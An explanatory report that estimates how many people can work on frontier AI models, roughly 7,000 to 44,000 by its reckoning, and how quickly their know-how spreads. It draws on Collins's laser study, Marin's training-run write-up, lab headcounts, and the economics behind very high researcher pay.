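# The AI Talent Pool and the Spread of AI Know-How: How Many People Can Work on Frontier AI, and How Fast Their Expertise Travels

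## What does a person need to know to build a frontier AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The few organisations that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Training these models takes many kinds of know-how. Anyone can read some of it in papers, but people learn some of it only by working alongside others who already have it.

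The number of people who can work on frontier AI and the speed at which their expertise spreads depend on each other. If a new training method stays inside one lab for three years and takes a newcomer two more years to learn, few people will know it, and a lab that lost ten of them would be in trouble. If the method instead reaches rivals within months and a good engineer can learn it from released code, the pool will grow quickly and any one departure will matter less. A count of today's experts is therefore of little use without some idea of how quickly others can become experts.

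Building a model takes people, data and compute, which is the computing power labs use to run experiments and to train and serve models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists algorithms instead of people, which is nearly the same thing because researchers produce the algorithms. Compute is very expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

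### The steps and the people who do them

Work on a model starts with data. Engineers gather huge amounts of text, code and images, filter out the junk and decide how much of each source to use. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), engineers who train small open models rate data curation as by far the largest influence on the result, and warn that the obvious choice is often wrong. For example, a large share of scientific papers can make a small model worse because the papers' style is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal training text.

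The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens. An algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. The people in charge of the run constantly watch the loss, which measures the prediction error. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something useful, for instance by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Evaluation means testing the model during training and before release. All of this depends on thousands of chips working as one machine.

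Research scientists choose experiments and interpret the results, mostly in pretraining, post-training and evaluation design. Research engineers build the data pipelines and training code and keep the runs going. Infrastructure engineers maintain the computing systems. Labs divide these roles loosely, and Anthropic advertises *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* as a single job. Another Anthropic posting, for a research engineer on large pretraining runs, asks for someone who can debug anything from hardware errors and networking to training behaviour, and who will deal with faults that "can't wait for tomorrow" during a launch.

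The Hugging Face engineers estimate that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and that post-training, images and extra languages would take a few more people. Llama 3 is far behind the current frontier, and the estimate seems to assume that these people have done it before. The engineers also say that people learn to train models by doing it, so a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year.

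### What the papers left out of a laser

Some know-how is codified, or written down in papers, documents or code that others can copy. The rest is tacit, a term that goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi. People hold tacit knowledge as skill and judgement and pass it on mainly by working together.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories tried to learn to build a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A considerable literature on the laser soon appeared, yet Collins met nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, internal reports included, though several had tried. The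 laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had sent someone to work there.

Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Learning through go-betweens did not work either. Twice, scientists told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser.

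Not everything that failed to travel was tacit, though. Some of it was secret. One scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and others answered questions while volunteering nothing. So when people cannot copy a result from the published papers, it doesn't follow that nobody could have written the missing part down. Collins also picked a new, experimental field because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there, and he noted that a later article on the laser was far more detailed, down to manufacturers' part numbers. (A university group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.)

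Lewis Tunstall, one of the people behind the Hugging Face playbook, makes much the same complaint about AI in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. But anyone can copy code exactly, whereas one British group built what looked like a perfect replica of somebody else's laser, could not make it work and gave up. The tacit knowledge in AI therefore probably lies less in building things and more in judgement, such as knowing what an odd curve on a screen means.

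### An unstable training run

Marin, an open lab that publishes its code and data along with its models, has left an unusually frank record of this kind of problem. In 2025 its team was pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters, using a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. Loss should fall smoothly, but it kept jumping up and recovering, far more often than it had in the smaller model. The team asked other people whether this was a problem. According to Marin's informal write-up, some said the run was already doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

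The team tried the usual remedies. Spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients (the signals used to adjust each parameter), so at around step 56,000 they capped the gradients more tightly. At around step 72,000 they began to limit the updates themselves. At the suggestion of another researcher, Luca Soldaini, they also skipped the most abnormal steps. The spikes became milder but continued, and by step 80,000, about 2.7 trillion tokens in, they had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored history stopped them for a few thousand steps. A different optimizer looked promising at first but also failed.

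QK-Norm, a small change to the attention layers, stopped the spikes. Attention layers relate each token to the ones before it, and QK-Norm rescales two sets of their internal values to keep those values from growing out of control. The team added it in the middle of the run and kept the parameters they had already trained.

Other labs had published reports in favour of QK-Norm, and the Marin team knew it was a good idea. But they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a trial 70-billion-parameter model without it, and had concluded that they could leave it out again. The codified part of the answer fits in a sentence, but the team also had to recognise that this particular run had the fault QK-Norm fixes, which they did by ruling out the alternatives.

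Late in the run, the training loss shifted abruptly while the loss on held-out text did not, so the team inferred that the data had changed and the model was sound. They traced the shift to a poor method of shuffling the data. The model also scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because test questions had leaked into its training data. Leaks normally raise scores, but the leaked copies used a different format, and the model did much worse on the standard one.

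A 32-billion-parameter model is small by frontier standards, and staff at frontier labs have presumably seen many more runs go wrong. But researchers eventually write down some of this judgement as they work out the causes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used QK-Norm in every run, which removed the source of trouble in attention. They still saw what they call time-bomb spikes, where a run looks healthy until much of the compute has been used, then deteriorates for good. They traced these spikes to rounding. The standard optimizer lets the scores that the final layer gives to each possible next token drift towards extreme values. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every score would not change the prediction. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and as the scores grow, rounding blurs the small differences that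 determine the prediction. Using a simpler optimizer for the final layer, or more precise arithmetic there, kept the runs stable.

These experiments used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the general problem remains. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, still describes loss spikes as a recurring instability. In the family's 32-billion-parameter model, nearly half of the spikes came after the first 40% of training.

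### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether in pretraining, in post-training or when running the finished model. QK-Norm is one example. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others, such as a lab's own end-to-end training pipeline, run to tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight's length is a poor guide to its value. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, could be given away in a phone call, which is why labs worry about guarding such ideas.

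Insights matter so much because they let a lab do more with the same compute. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that missed a year's worth of insights would need almost three times as much compute (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8) to keep up.

### Experiments and research taste

Finding an insight can be very expensive even when it is easy to pass on, and AI companies' compute spending reflects this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development compute spending that went into the final training runs of their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock market filings disclosed their spending, it was 22.6% of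 $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Developers spend so much on experiments mostly because thinking hard does not reveal what will work. The Hugging Face engineers start from a proven design, test changes in the shortest runs they can, and keep a change only when a test shows that it helps. Results from small runs sometimes fail to hold in big ones, so promising ideas need testing again at larger scale. Even careful teams make mistakes, and the Hugging Face team restarted its main run after a trillion tokens. At a frontier lab such a mistake costs far more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that before a long run you want to be sure you have "algorithmically got the right thing".

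A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some of this work by copying what others have found to work, and so put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's figure fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Leaving video models out of the final runs also lowers MiniMax's share to roughly 12%, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound.

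No lab can test everything, so choosing well matters a great deal. Researchers call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, as distinct from implementation, which is coding and debugging. The paper measures the experimental part of taste by dividing the compute an expert needs to reach a given score by the compute someone else needs to reach it. A person who takes 20 hours on one chip, where the expert took 40, has twice the expert's taste. Taste in this sense works like extra compute, and labs with little compute have to rely on it. Epoch AI points to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose researchers developed a new form of attention and a new reinforcement learning method that others admired.

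AI systems now have some of this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts and 20 AI models propose experiments on eight research tasks, and the same AI coding agent carried out all their instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. However, the tasks were ready-made and gave quick, easily checked feedback.

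Models look weaker at deciding what to investigate, though this is harder to test. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, which other AI agents then attempted. AI judges found 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But when the models ranked their own proposals, there was no evidence that their first choice was better than the experiment they had written down first. Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which looked at AI agents inside four frontier labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

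## How many people can do this work?

Published estimates range from fewer than 1,000 people to several hundred thousand, mostly because they count different groups. Depending on the estimate, "AI talent" can include people who list machine learning on an online profile, people who published a paper on image recognition in 2011, or people who can work out why a large training run has gone wrong.

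Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separate two questions that any count has to answer: what makes a job an AI job, and which visible sign, such as a job title or a listed skill, identifies those jobs in the data. The choice of sign often settles the first question too, because researchers can count only what somebody has recorded. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* adds that counts by occupation or skill can include too many loosely related jobs and miss new technical roles that fit no existing category. Counts of frontier lab staff probably miss many of these roles, since the labs blur the line between scientist and engineer even in their own job postings.

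Some organizations have tried to define AI workers more carefully. The *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), distinguishes between people who make AI models, at any stage from curating data to deploying the finished product, and a broader group who work on AI hardware. The European think tank interface sorts AI workers into three levels, because two software engineers with the same title may do quite different work. One may spend 80% of her time on machine learning while the other writes only conventional software. The bottom level includes non-technical staff at AI companies and people who are just interested in AI. The middle level includes developers and data scientists who use basic machine learning. Few people at these two levels would be much use on a frontier training run, but they probably make up most of the largest published counts.

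### People with AI on their profile or a paper to their name

The widest recent count comes from CBRE, a commercial property company that studies where skilled workers live. It put the AI-skilled workforce of the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, up 45% in a year. The State of AI traced the number to LinkedIn, where members describe their own occupation and skills, and LinkedIn does not guarantee their accuracy. Part of the 45% rise probably comes from people who kept the same job and added a fashionable skill to their profile.

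Zeki Data, a British company that tracks scientists and engineers, uses a stricter test. It looks for people outside China who have left public evidence of AI work, such as research, deposited datasets and new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses Zeki's data to count "top AI authors and inventors" by country. In 2025 the United States had 220,520, India 50,460, Germany 48,520, the United Kingdom 34,370 and Canada 31,450. The 21 countries in the report's chart total about 523,000. Zeki's figure for the United States and Canada together is about 252,000, a third of CBRE's, though CBRE's is more recent.

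The work a person has produced is better evidence than the skills they claim, but it is still weak evidence of whether they could help train a frontier model. The most common specialisms among the people Zeki identifies include healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision, and software engineering. In South Korea, a fifth specialise in hardware and connected devices. Many of these specialists are surely excellent at their work, but it is different work from training frontier models.

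Counts of "top" AI talent also depend on how broadly "top" is defined. According to HRTech Cube, Zeki's 2024 report covered 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers worldwide. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) announced a report on the top 800,000. The number of highly skilled people can't have grown nearly sixfold in a year, so Zeki must have changed whom it included.

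Zeki's method misses two groups that matter a great deal for frontier AI. One is everybody in China, which produced 30 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025 and 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. The other is people whose employers publish little. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as size, about several of their largest systems. Counting by public output works worst at the frontier, because a researcher who joined one of these companies straight from university and has worked on pretraining ever since may have left no public trace.

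A third wide count, which covers China, comes from conference papers. Conferences are often the most prestigious places to publish in computer science, so Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) collected the papers from 89 major ones for *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They found almost 900,000 different author names between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 36.3%, or roughly 325,000, appeared on at least one paper at an AI conference, defined broadly to include computer vision, language processing and web search.

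The figure of 325,000 counts distinct names, so two researchers called Wei Zhang would count as one person, and a researcher who sometimes uses a middle initial might count as two. When the three economists tried to match the 900,000 names to online career profiles, they found a single clear match for about 276,600, less than a third. Only about 150,000 of those profiles listed both a degree and a job. China leads the world in AI publications but accounted for no more than 6% of the matched authors, so the career details mostly describe people elsewhere.

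A bigger problem for estimating today's talent pool is that one paper in 24 years is enough to get onto the list. It includes people who have retired, students who published once and left research, and many who worked on methods no longer in use. Miserocchi and colleagues note that most of the AI papers predate large language models. The list also stops in 2023, so it leaves out anyone who first published after that. It also leaves out the engineers who keep large clusters running, since they seldom write papers.

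A narrower count from the same research may be more informative. About 18,000 people first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations between 2017 and 2020. It is one of the three most influential AI conferences and focuses on the neural network methods behind current models. The conference rejected many of these papers, so this figure too counts everyone who tried, not only those whose papers were accepted. Still, 18,000 newcomers at one conference in four years, before ChatGPT made the field famous, suggests that tens of thousands of people have some real research experience in the right area.

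Conference attendance is a less useful measure. Nearly 20,000 people registered for NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in 2024, but anyone can buy a ticket. Attendees include recruiters, investors, journalists and students at their first conference, while many experienced researchers don't go.

### The staff of frontier labs

Counting the people who already do this work avoids having to guess who could. There are few labs, and reporters and investors watch them closely.

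Their headcounts are not quite comparable, though. Epoch AI gathers staff numbers from company statements and press reports and tries to include only full-time, permanent employees. For companies that mostly do other things, it counts only the main AI division, such as Google DeepMind at Google. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, whereas many of the people who do those jobs for Google DeepMind work elsewhere in Google. Labs also differ in what work they buy from outside. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found 27 vacancies at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in March 2026 for producing and labelling training data by hand, and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

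Anthropic's headcount is now the most reliable, because the company had to file documents with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 4,000, but this is a round number from a news article about pay in London and may be somewhat out of date.

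These companies were small until recently. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported at the time that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within a year, apparently 2023. It had about 940 at the end of 2024. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, puts the growth in Anthropic's workforce over the latest year at about 170%, which implies fewer than 2,000 employees in September 2025. So even if nobody left, more than 60% of the staff had been there less than a year. That fits an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), that the median employee has been there about nine months.

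Many of the new arrivals were not researchers. Technical employees made up 56% of Anthropic's staff in 2026, down from 61% a year earlier, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. With 5,300 employees, that is just under 3,000 technical staff. This is an upper limit on the number who build models, since technical staff presumably also include engineers who make the apps, connect customers' systems and keep the service online.

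Job vacancies suggest a much smaller number. Denain and Hutcheson found that research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while selling the products and helping customers adopt them accounted for 31% and 28%. If 12% of Anthropic's employees did research, that would be about 640 people. But vacancies show where a company is growing, so a company that hired researchers before salespeople will have a larger share of researchers on its staff than in its open roles. The research category may also exclude some engineers who are essential to training. Anthropic therefore probably has between 640 and 3,000 people building its models, and little public evidence narrows that range.

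Headcount also measures less of the work than it used to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study, found that by August 2026 the AI agents that employees direct worked six hours for every hour of human work. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research organisations. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and engineers spend more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its work.

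The kind of person who can do this work is changing. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation skills. Someone with good judgement and mediocre coding skills may now be able to do work she couldn't have done in 2023. But the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, so the company seems less willing to hire people who haven't yet developed that judgement.

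### The names on a technical report

Some labs list the people who worked on a new model in its technical report. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists more than 3,000 people, Meta's on Llama 3 (2024) lists more than 500, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 (2023) lists nearly 300. DeepSeek's report on V3 (December 2024) lists about 200, some of whom labelled data or worked on business and compliance.

Google's contributor list is fifteen times as long as DeepSeek's, but the lists follow different rules, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder Google's model was to build. Meta listed only people who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project. Google evidently included people much more broadly, and a company that puts a model into search, phones and office software has many more people with some claim to have contributed. DeepSeek had a narrower product and could also draw on years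 of published work by people not on its list.

The shorter lists are therefore the better guide to how many people one model takes. A lean and capable team of 150 to 200 could build a model close to the frontier at the end of 2024, but the number needed depends on when the team starts. The Hugging Face engineers estimate that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, whose report lists more than 500 names. Meta's people were working out a recipe at a scale they had not tried before, and they also did the post-training, the safety testing and much else. The two or three would repeat only the pretraining, using methods that are already known.

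People on the list could not necessarily do the same thing elsewhere. On a team of 200, one person may know the data filters thoroughly but have only a vague idea of why the optimizer settings were chosen. In Collins's study, scientists who knew every detail of the laser but had never built one could not pass on the ability to make it work. Twenty people from different parts of a lab might be able to start a new one, but twenty from the data team probably could not. A single total doesn't reflect this difference because it counts everyone the same.

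### Fewer than 1,000, or hundreds of thousands

The smallest well-known estimate is that fewer than 1,000 researchers can build a new frontier model. The interviewer suggested this figure in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), and Naveen Rao, then in charge of AI at the software company Databricks, replied, "Yeah."

In the interview, Rao also distinguished the people who come up with the next big idea from those who build the software and cloud systems to support it, whom he called infrastructure talent. He thought the second group was growing, but said that finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James". The estimate of under 1,000 therefore leaves out many of the people a lab needs to train a model.

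Eight months later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave CNBC a very different number. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as saying that there were probably many thousands of suitable people OpenAI could find, and "tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of people in the world" capable of the work. He said some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names". But he also described the bet behind the huge pay offers as a hope that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the few algorithmic ideas still needed for superintelligence.

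Both men had reasons to lean the way they did. Rao had sold his previous company, MosaicML, to Databricks for $1.3 billion the year before, and was recruiting researchers. Altman had complained that Meta was making enormous offers to his staff, and a chief executive in that position would like everyone to believe that the people leaving are replaceable. These motives are no reason to dismiss either man, but neither offered a count.

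Rao and Altman were also answering different questions. Rao was asked who can build a frontier model, which suggests people who could do it now, mostly because they have done something similar before. Altman was talking about people who could do the work if someone found them and gave them the chance. Someone finishing a physics doctorate in Warsaw might belong in Altman's group but certainly not in Rao's. Both numbers could be roughly right, and how much they differ in practice depends on how long it takes people to move from Altman's group to Rao's.

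Rao's number looks too low if it means everyone who does the work. A week after the interview appeared, DeepSeek published its list of about 200 people. Google's list, published seven months later, was more than three times as long as Rao's entire pool. Even if only a quarter of those people worked on the model itself, they would nearly fill that pool. Rao also said that Meta and xAI had caught up with the leaders very quickly. He attributed this to a slowdown in progress, but later models don't support that explanation. Their speed is easier to explain if more people had the necessary skills than he thought, or if a few skilled hires could teach their colleagues.

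The same disagreement took place in 2017. In October, Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reported that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. The figure came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI expertise. In December, the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent put the number of AI researchers and practitioners at 300,000, about 200,000 in industry and 100,000 in universities. Journalists quoted both figures for years. Element AI soon revised its own to about 22,000, this time counting people with doctorates.

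None of these numbers has much to do with today's frontier AI. In 2017 the transformer was a few months old and nobody had trained a large language model of the modern kind. Within about six years, enough people had done so to staff several competing companies. In 2017 these people were either already in the wider pool or still at school.

### An estimate for late 2026

This section estimates how many people could do a useful share of the work on a frontier model within a few months of joining a lab. The estimate includes research scientists, research engineers and the infrastructure engineers who support training, but not people who would first need a year or more of preparation. The total is the number of people already doing such work plus capable people elsewhere.

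Anthropic and OpenAI have about 9,300 employees between them. The low case assumes that 12% of them build models. That is the share of Anthropic's job openings that are in research, and it is probably too low for both companies' actual staff. The high case assumes 40%, which would mean that about seven in ten of Anthropic's technical employees work on models.

The estimate for Google DeepMind is 1,000 people in the low case, which is a guess, and 3,000 in the high case, which is roughly everyone on the Gemini 2.5 list. The estimates for Meta and xAI combined are 500 and 1,500, based on even less evidence. Stanford HAI's list of organisations that produced notable models in 2025 includes eight Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu and Ant Group. The low estimate is 150 people at each, about the number on DeepSeek's list excluding data labellers and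 business staff. The high estimate is an average of 400 each, because Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger companies than DeepSeek.

The people outside these labs include former employees, founders of start-ups, academics, and engineers at chipmakers, cloud companies and open projects such as Marin. No source gives a count of them. The estimate treats 1% of the roughly 325,000 authors from AI conferences as qualified in the low case and 10% in the high case. Both percentages are guesses. The pool of authors includes many people who left the field long ago, which makes the estimate too high, and leaves out engineers who never published, which makes it too low.

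| Group | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI (9,300 staff) | 12%: 1,100 | 40%: 3,700 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Meta and xAI | 500 | 1,500 |
| Eight Chinese companies | 150 each: 1,200 | 400 each: 3,200 |
| All of these labs | 3,800 | 11,400 |
| Elsewhere (325,000 conference authors) | 1%: 3,300 | 10%: 32,500 |
| Total | 7,100 | 43,900 |

The result is between about 7,000 and 44,000 people. This total counts a few people twice, because some lab employees are also conference authors, but the other errors are much larger.

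Nearly all the uncertainty is about people outside the labs. Raising the share of Anthropic and OpenAI staff who build models from 12% to 24% would add about 1,100 people to the low case, while raising the share of conference authors who qualify from 1% to 2% would add about three times as many. In the high case, three quarters of the pool has left these labs or never worked at one. Better headcount data would therefore help less than knowing how well able university researchers perform in their first six months at a lab.

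Most of the roughly 4,000 people who earn doctorates in computer science and electrical engineering from American universities each year have never worked on a large training run, which is a reason for the low case to count few outsiders. For Altman's hundreds of thousands to be right, more than a quarter of everyone who published at an AI conference between 2000 and 2023 would have to be ready for a frontier lab within months, which is hard to believe. Reaching Rao's 1,000 would mean excluding everyone outside the labs and about three quarters of the people the low case places inside them, which would be reasonable if the question were who could lead the work.

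## Do very high salaries show that capable people are rare?

Technology companies have reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each. Forbes Hrvatska's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake*, which relays a Euronews article, says that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, and that this scarcity explains the nine-figure pay. If that is right, such high pay supports the lowest estimates of the talent pool.

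A very high salary offer shows that a company badly wants one person and thinks the next candidate is worse. It doesn't show how much worse, or how many other people are nearly as good. Pay rises when companies want more capable people than they can find, but it also depends on how much a company stands to gain from a hire and on whether the next best candidate would do.

### Twenty years of pay records

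The best evidence on what AI researchers earn comes from US Census Bureau job records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked these records to published papers and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

Linking authors to job records was difficult because a paper gives an author's name and institution but no home address or date of birth. The economists looked for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution, then searched the job records for one who had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63% of paper-author pairs. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published most in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation. The earnings come from employers' filings, so the economists could keep following people who stopped publishing,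 as many do after leaving a university for a company.

The top 1% of AI researchers in companies earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap between the two groups grew about fivefold. Among scientists of all kinds, it grew by 75%. AI researchers who left universities for companies earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved from one university to another, compared with 23% more for scientists in general.

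Average pay rose much less than top pay. Men doing AI research in industry earned $120,000 on average in 2001–2010 and $158,000 in 2011–2021, an increase of about a third. Pay for top-earning men rose about 80%, from $249,000 to $450,000. Over the same periods, the number of AI researchers in industry grew from about 7,500 to 18,000. If companies had been short of capable people in general, they would probably have had to raise average pay more to hire that many.

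However, the records stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the top 1% of 18,000 people is only 180. The earnings include shares that employees had received and options they had exercised, so some of the rise probably reflects the soaring share prices of big technology companies. But they leave out unexercised options and any later gains on shares, so they probably understate how much the richest researchers made.

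### The offers of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering top researchers and executives at rival labs pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*.

*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, by the commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), compares conflicting statements from the people involved about a reported $100 million signing bonus. Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and fairly cheap compared with the value a company creates. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the number combined several kinds of pay. Such totals are usually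 paid out over several years, so they aren't annual salaries.

Company averages are firmer but harder to interpret. The Journal put OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. This doesn't show that everyone there is a rare talent, because a few very large awards could account for much of the average. With about 4,000 employees, the total is $6 billion, and 20 people receiving $100 million each would account for a third of it.

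Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.711 billion in its latest reported quarter, or about $322,000 per employee, and nearly two-thirds of that was stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Its salaries look more ordinary. Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore, filings show* reports Business Insider's analysis of Anthropic's visa filings for about 80 roles, in which base pay for technical staff ranged from $133,952 to $1.38 million and only two roles paid more than $1 million.

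The largest fortunes are the weakest evidence of what a company was willing to pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that Anthropic's outstanding options and stock awards come to nearly $44 million per employee at $83 a share. But the options let their holders buy shares at an average of $2.91. Most of that money comes from the rise in the share price since the grants, which neither side could have counted on when they agreed the pay.

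### How a small edge can be worth a fortune

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why first-rank performers earn so much more than second-rank ones when most of the audience can barely tell them apart. His explanation, as described in the Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars*, depends on two conditions. First, quantity can't easily make up for quality, since several mediocre singers don't add up to one great one. Second, one person's work can reach many buyers at little extra cost, as a recording does. When both hold, nearly everyone chooses the slightly better performer, who ends up with most of the money. Economists call this the superstar effect.

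Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that both conditions hold in AI. A better training method goes into a model that can serve nearly a billion users, so one person's work reaches a huge market. Hiring more researchers doesn't make up for weaker judgement, because compute limits how many experiments a lab can run. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get insights from the same two.

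Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on experiments and has two candidates to direct them. With the better candidate, the same experiments would yield 1% more useful results. To get the same results with the other candidate, the lab would have to buy roughly 1% more experiments, at a cost of $100 million. The better candidate is therefore worth up to $100 million a year more, even though no interviewer could reliably detect a 1% difference.

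A budget of $10 billion is realistic. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, though that presumably includes salaries. Both figures include more than experiments, but experiments probably make up a large part of each.

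If the lab's budget were $100 million instead, the same 1% edge would be worth only $1 million. So when budgets grow a hundredfold, pay at the top can grow a hundredfold too, without anyone becoming more skilled or capable people becoming rarer. This fits Akcigit and colleagues' finding that top pay in industry rose sharply in the 2010s, when technology companies were investing heavily in computing for AI.

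The example only works for someone whose judgement affects the whole budget. A researcher who directs $1 billion of it would have to be 10% better than the next candidate to be worth an extra $100 million, and one who directs $100 million would have to be twice as good. The $100 million is also an upper limit, because if a third candidate were just as good as the first, the lab could make them compete for the job and pay far less. Epoch AI similarly argues in a note that one more superstar adds little if a lab already has many. So very high pay suggests that the very best people are few, or at least that labs believe they are, but thousands of people could still be only 1% behind.

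Labs may not be able to tell who the best people are. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality and says labs may misjudge how much it matters. If they do, they may be paying partly for reputation. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) notes that economists disagree about how success relates to talent. Rosen thought stars were at least somewhat better than their rivals, while Adler thinks stars can emerge among equally talented artists because people like to follow the same performers as everyone else. Labs have a similar motive, since a famous researcher helps attract other researchers and investors.

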